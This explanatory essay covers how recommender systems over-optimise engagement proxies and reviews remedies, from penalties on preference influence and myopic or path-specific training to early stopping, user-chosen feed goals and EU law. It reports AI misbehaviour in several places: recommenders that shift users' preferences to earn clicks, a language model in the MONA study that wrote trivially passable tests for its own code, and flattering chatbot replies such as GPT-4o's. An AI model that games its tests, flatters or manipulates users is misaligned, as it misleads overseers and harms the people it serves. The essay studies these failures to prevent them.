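For the long-horizon recommender, the penalty reduced engagement by 30% but greatly increased the value of its choices by the other two standards. The rise in the sum is weak evidence of success, because the penalised systems were trained to raise it. The team trained these recommenders directly on the simulated users, which a company could not safely do with real people. When the team instead trained them on a model learned from records, the penalty still raised the sum, from 3.36 to 15.52, and reduced engagement by 14%.

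The researchers designed the simulated users so that a long-horizon system would gain by changing them. Real users' preferences may be much harder to infer. A random feed is also an odd model of life without a recommender. The penalty would discourage good changes too, such as leading someone to a language course she is glad she found.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight objectives for people whose preferences change, and concludes that all eight either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious. One objective judges outcomes by the person's initial preferences. In one example, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate it once he was one, so an assistant that serves his initial wish pushes him into a life he dislikes. Another objective allows only policies that every possible version of the person would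 prefer to having no system at all. In some of the examples, the only such policy is to do nothing.

### Removing the reward for influence

Myopic training removes the reward for influence that produces results only later, such as getting a user to prefer extreme items. But Carroll and colleagues point out in a 2024 paper that clickbait gets an immediate click even though it reduces trust later, so a myopic system always chooses it, while a long-horizon system has an incentive to stop.

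Myopia can also fail when companies repeatedly select the best-performing versions of a system, as Krueger and colleagues' earlier experiments showed. Their proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner among separate copies of the environment so it doesn't benefit from changes it caused. This worked in simple tests but not in their simulated news feed.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to remove one route to reward and leave the others. A recommendation can earn a click because the user likes it, or it can change what she likes and so earn clicks later. The method calculates reward as if her preferences had followed a default course that the recommendation could not affect, so the system gets no reward for changing them.

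In the example of the extreme items, a path-specific objective that holds the user's preferences fixed does not reward the system for converting her, so it shows her moderate items. If a friend converts her instead, the system shows her extreme items to match her new taste. The objective gives it no incentive to change her preferences in either direction.

Farquhar's team tested removing the incentive to influence users in Krueger's simulated feed. This slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Some drift continued because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, even when a system chose the content at random. Removing the incentive therefore keeps people safe only if unintended influence is mostly harmless. Designers also can't generally measure these effects over several steps by experiment,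 so they need a simulation or extra assumptions.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to keep some foresight in myopic training. An overseer rates how useful each action is likely to be later, and the system learns from that rating instead of from what later happens. In one test, a language model wrote both a program and the tests for it. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. The new method scored lower on the model's own tests but produced better programs. The researchers did not test the method on recommenders. They don't recommend it for today's systems because it may stop them from finding good strategies that the overseer wouldn't recognise. The method also can't prevent flattery that wins approval in a single reply.

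### A second system that sends people away

*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) keeps the engagement maximiser and adds a second module to counteract it. The first module gains a point when a user accepts a recommendation and loses one when she rejects it. The second gains a point when she avoids content and loses one when she stays too long.

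The team tested the pair on simulated users whose choices mixed habit with planning. When each module learned only from its own results, compulsive use fell, but many users eventually left the service. Slowing the engagement module's learning helped. Letting both modules learn from every interaction also helped, because it made a balance between short visits and other activities more stable. The baseline was an aggressive system with two modules that both maximised engagement, so the experiment doesn't show how much the pair would improve on an ordinary feed. The short paper also gives no figures for the size of the improvement.

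A company would need a reason to keep the second module running. A subscription service that earns the same from short and long visits has less to lose by doing so than a service that sells advertisements by the minute.

### Limits on how hard a system optimises

If a proxy is a good guide at first and misleading later, a designer can stop optimising it before it becomes misleading. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested how often proxies behave this way in small artificial environments, using proxies at various distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, optimising the proxy harder eventually lowered the true reward. That share depends on how the researchers generated the proxies, so it is weak evidence of how often the same thing happens in feeds.

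An early-stopping method can provably keep training on a proxy from reducing the true reward, if the designer knows roughly how bad the proxy can be. Suppose the directions in which the proxy and the true reward improve differ by at most 30 degrees. Any change less than 60 degrees from the proxy's direction is then less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, so it still helps. As training exhausts the easy improvements, limits on what the system can do force its changes further from the proxy's direction. Once they are 60 degrees away, they are no longer guaranteed to help, and the method stops training.

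Stopping early can sacrifice little value. If the resident with the fitness app stops at three hours of exercise, her week is worth 4.38, close to the best possible 4.47 and far above the 3.16 she gets from ten hours. But if the proxy would have stayed reliable, as it did in about four-fifths of the artificial cases, stopping early may sacrifice gains without any benefit in return.

A designer can also penalise a system for departing from a baseline, such as the current ranking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves a guarantee for this method. Measure the proxy and the true reward in standard deviations from their averages under the baseline, and let $r$ be their correlation there. The proxy then equals $r$ times the true reward plus an error of size $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. If $D$ is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy departs from the baseline, the policy can exploit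 that error by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)D}$. Therefore

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,D}}{r}$$

With $r = 0.8$, a policy that raises the proxy by 0.9 with $D = 1$ must raise the true reward by at least 0.375. If a policy raises the proxy by 1.2 but with $D = 4$, the guaranteed minimum gain in true reward is zero.

The penalty works best against strategies that the baseline almost never uses. In one of the paper's examples, a policy leaves cars stopped indefinitely on motorway slip roads, which human drivers hardly ever do. The penalty is much less useful if the baseline is already distorted. For example, a feed that stays close to last year's engagement ranking will keep most of that ranking's faults.

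### Feeds whose users set the goal

In a 2018 essay, Chollet proposed giving users control of a feed's objective. The feed would show people what it was optimising for and let them choose another goal, such as learning about a particular subject. It would always display how long they had spent on it, and would try to get them to leave once they reached a daily limit they had set.

*The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that already lets people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. But Cunningham's workshop found that on most platforms, at most a few percent of people use any ranking control other than choosing whom to follow. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1% and 10% of users opted out of its ranked feed.

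Low use of controls doesn't show that people are content with the default. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn that option on. When the numbers were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden. The default therefore made a large difference, although the other 65% did change the setting. One platform in the workshop increased the use of its controls up to tenfold by making them easier to find or prompting people to use them.

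A few people's choices can also improve everyone's feed. When Facebook trained its ranking on signals such as clicks on the "X" that dismisses a post, inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%. But people can abuse such controls, for example by reporting posts just because they disagree with them.

User control lets people choose the goal, but the system still needs a way to measure progress toward it. If someone asks her feed to teach her history, the system might count the history videos she finishes, which would reward entertaining myths as much as good lectures.

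### What European law bans

The European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of steering since February 2025. Article 5 forbids AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort behaviour, if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in harmful ways. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

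The manipulation ban covers a system's effects as well as its owner's aims, so a company can't avoid it just by saying it didn't intend the harm. The word "purposefully" still leaves it arguable whether the ban covers a technique that a system found by trial and error. The ban also requires significant harm, which excludes much of what feeds are accused of. For example, a ranking that makes 100 million evenings slightly worse may not significantly harm anyone. A chatbot that encourages a few users to return to drugs would be a much clearer case.

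Article 5 also bans some *social scoring*, by companies as well as governments. The ban applies when an AI system evaluates people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or occurs in an unrelated context. It doesn't cover rewards such as borrowing library books without a deposit, unless they amount to bad treatment of everyone else. The Act might not cover a fixed list of points like Yiwu's at all, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

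The Digital Services Act regulates feeds more directly. Platforms must explain the main factors in their recommendations and any options for changing them. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, and must assess and reduce the risks their services pose, including to elections and mental health. The Act does not specify what a feed should optimise.

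The right to an unprofiled feed helps only people who use it. In the 2020 experiments, the simplest version, a chronological feed, increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Companies can also make an unprofiled feed inconvenient to use. In October 2025, a Dutch court ordered Meta to stop switching people back to its profiled feed when they reopened the app.

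Other early cases under the Digital Services Act targeted features that encourage compulsive use. In August 2024, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw from the EU a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the law. This is not a final decision, and TikTok can contest it.

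### When a second proxy helps

Surveys, cross-party approval and estimated preference shifts are all proxies, so they could fail as clicks did. Carroll and colleagues call their 2022 metrics "alternate proxies" and add them together as a hedge, which can only work if the metrics don't all make the same mistakes.

With one test whose errors varied as much as the messages' true value, the city's top scorer out of 300 was worth about 2, against 2.8 for the best message. If the city averages two such tests whose errors have correlation $\rho$, the winner is worth about

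$$\frac{2.85}{\sqrt{1 + (1+\rho)/2}}$$

This is 2.3 if the errors are independent, but 2.04 if their correlation is 0.9, which is hardly better than using one test. OpenAI's live test of the flattering GPT-4o was a second measure of this weaker kind, since the test and the training both used thumbs ratings.

Averaging also protects poorly against rare, large errors. A message that scores 16 on one test because it is offensive and 0 on the other still averages 8 and will probably be chosen. Requiring a minimum score on each test would reject it. A second measure can also cover something the first leaves out. If the fitness app gave the same points for an hour with friends as for an hour of exercise, the resident would no longer have a reason to give up her friends.

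A platform can keep another measure out of the ranking and use it only to check the results. For example, it could ask a separate random sample of users whether they are glad of the time they spent. If managers start choosing rankings by those answers, they will be optimising for them too. But errors in the answers are far less likely to determine the outcome when managers choose among ten rankings a year than when a system chooses among millions of posts an hour.
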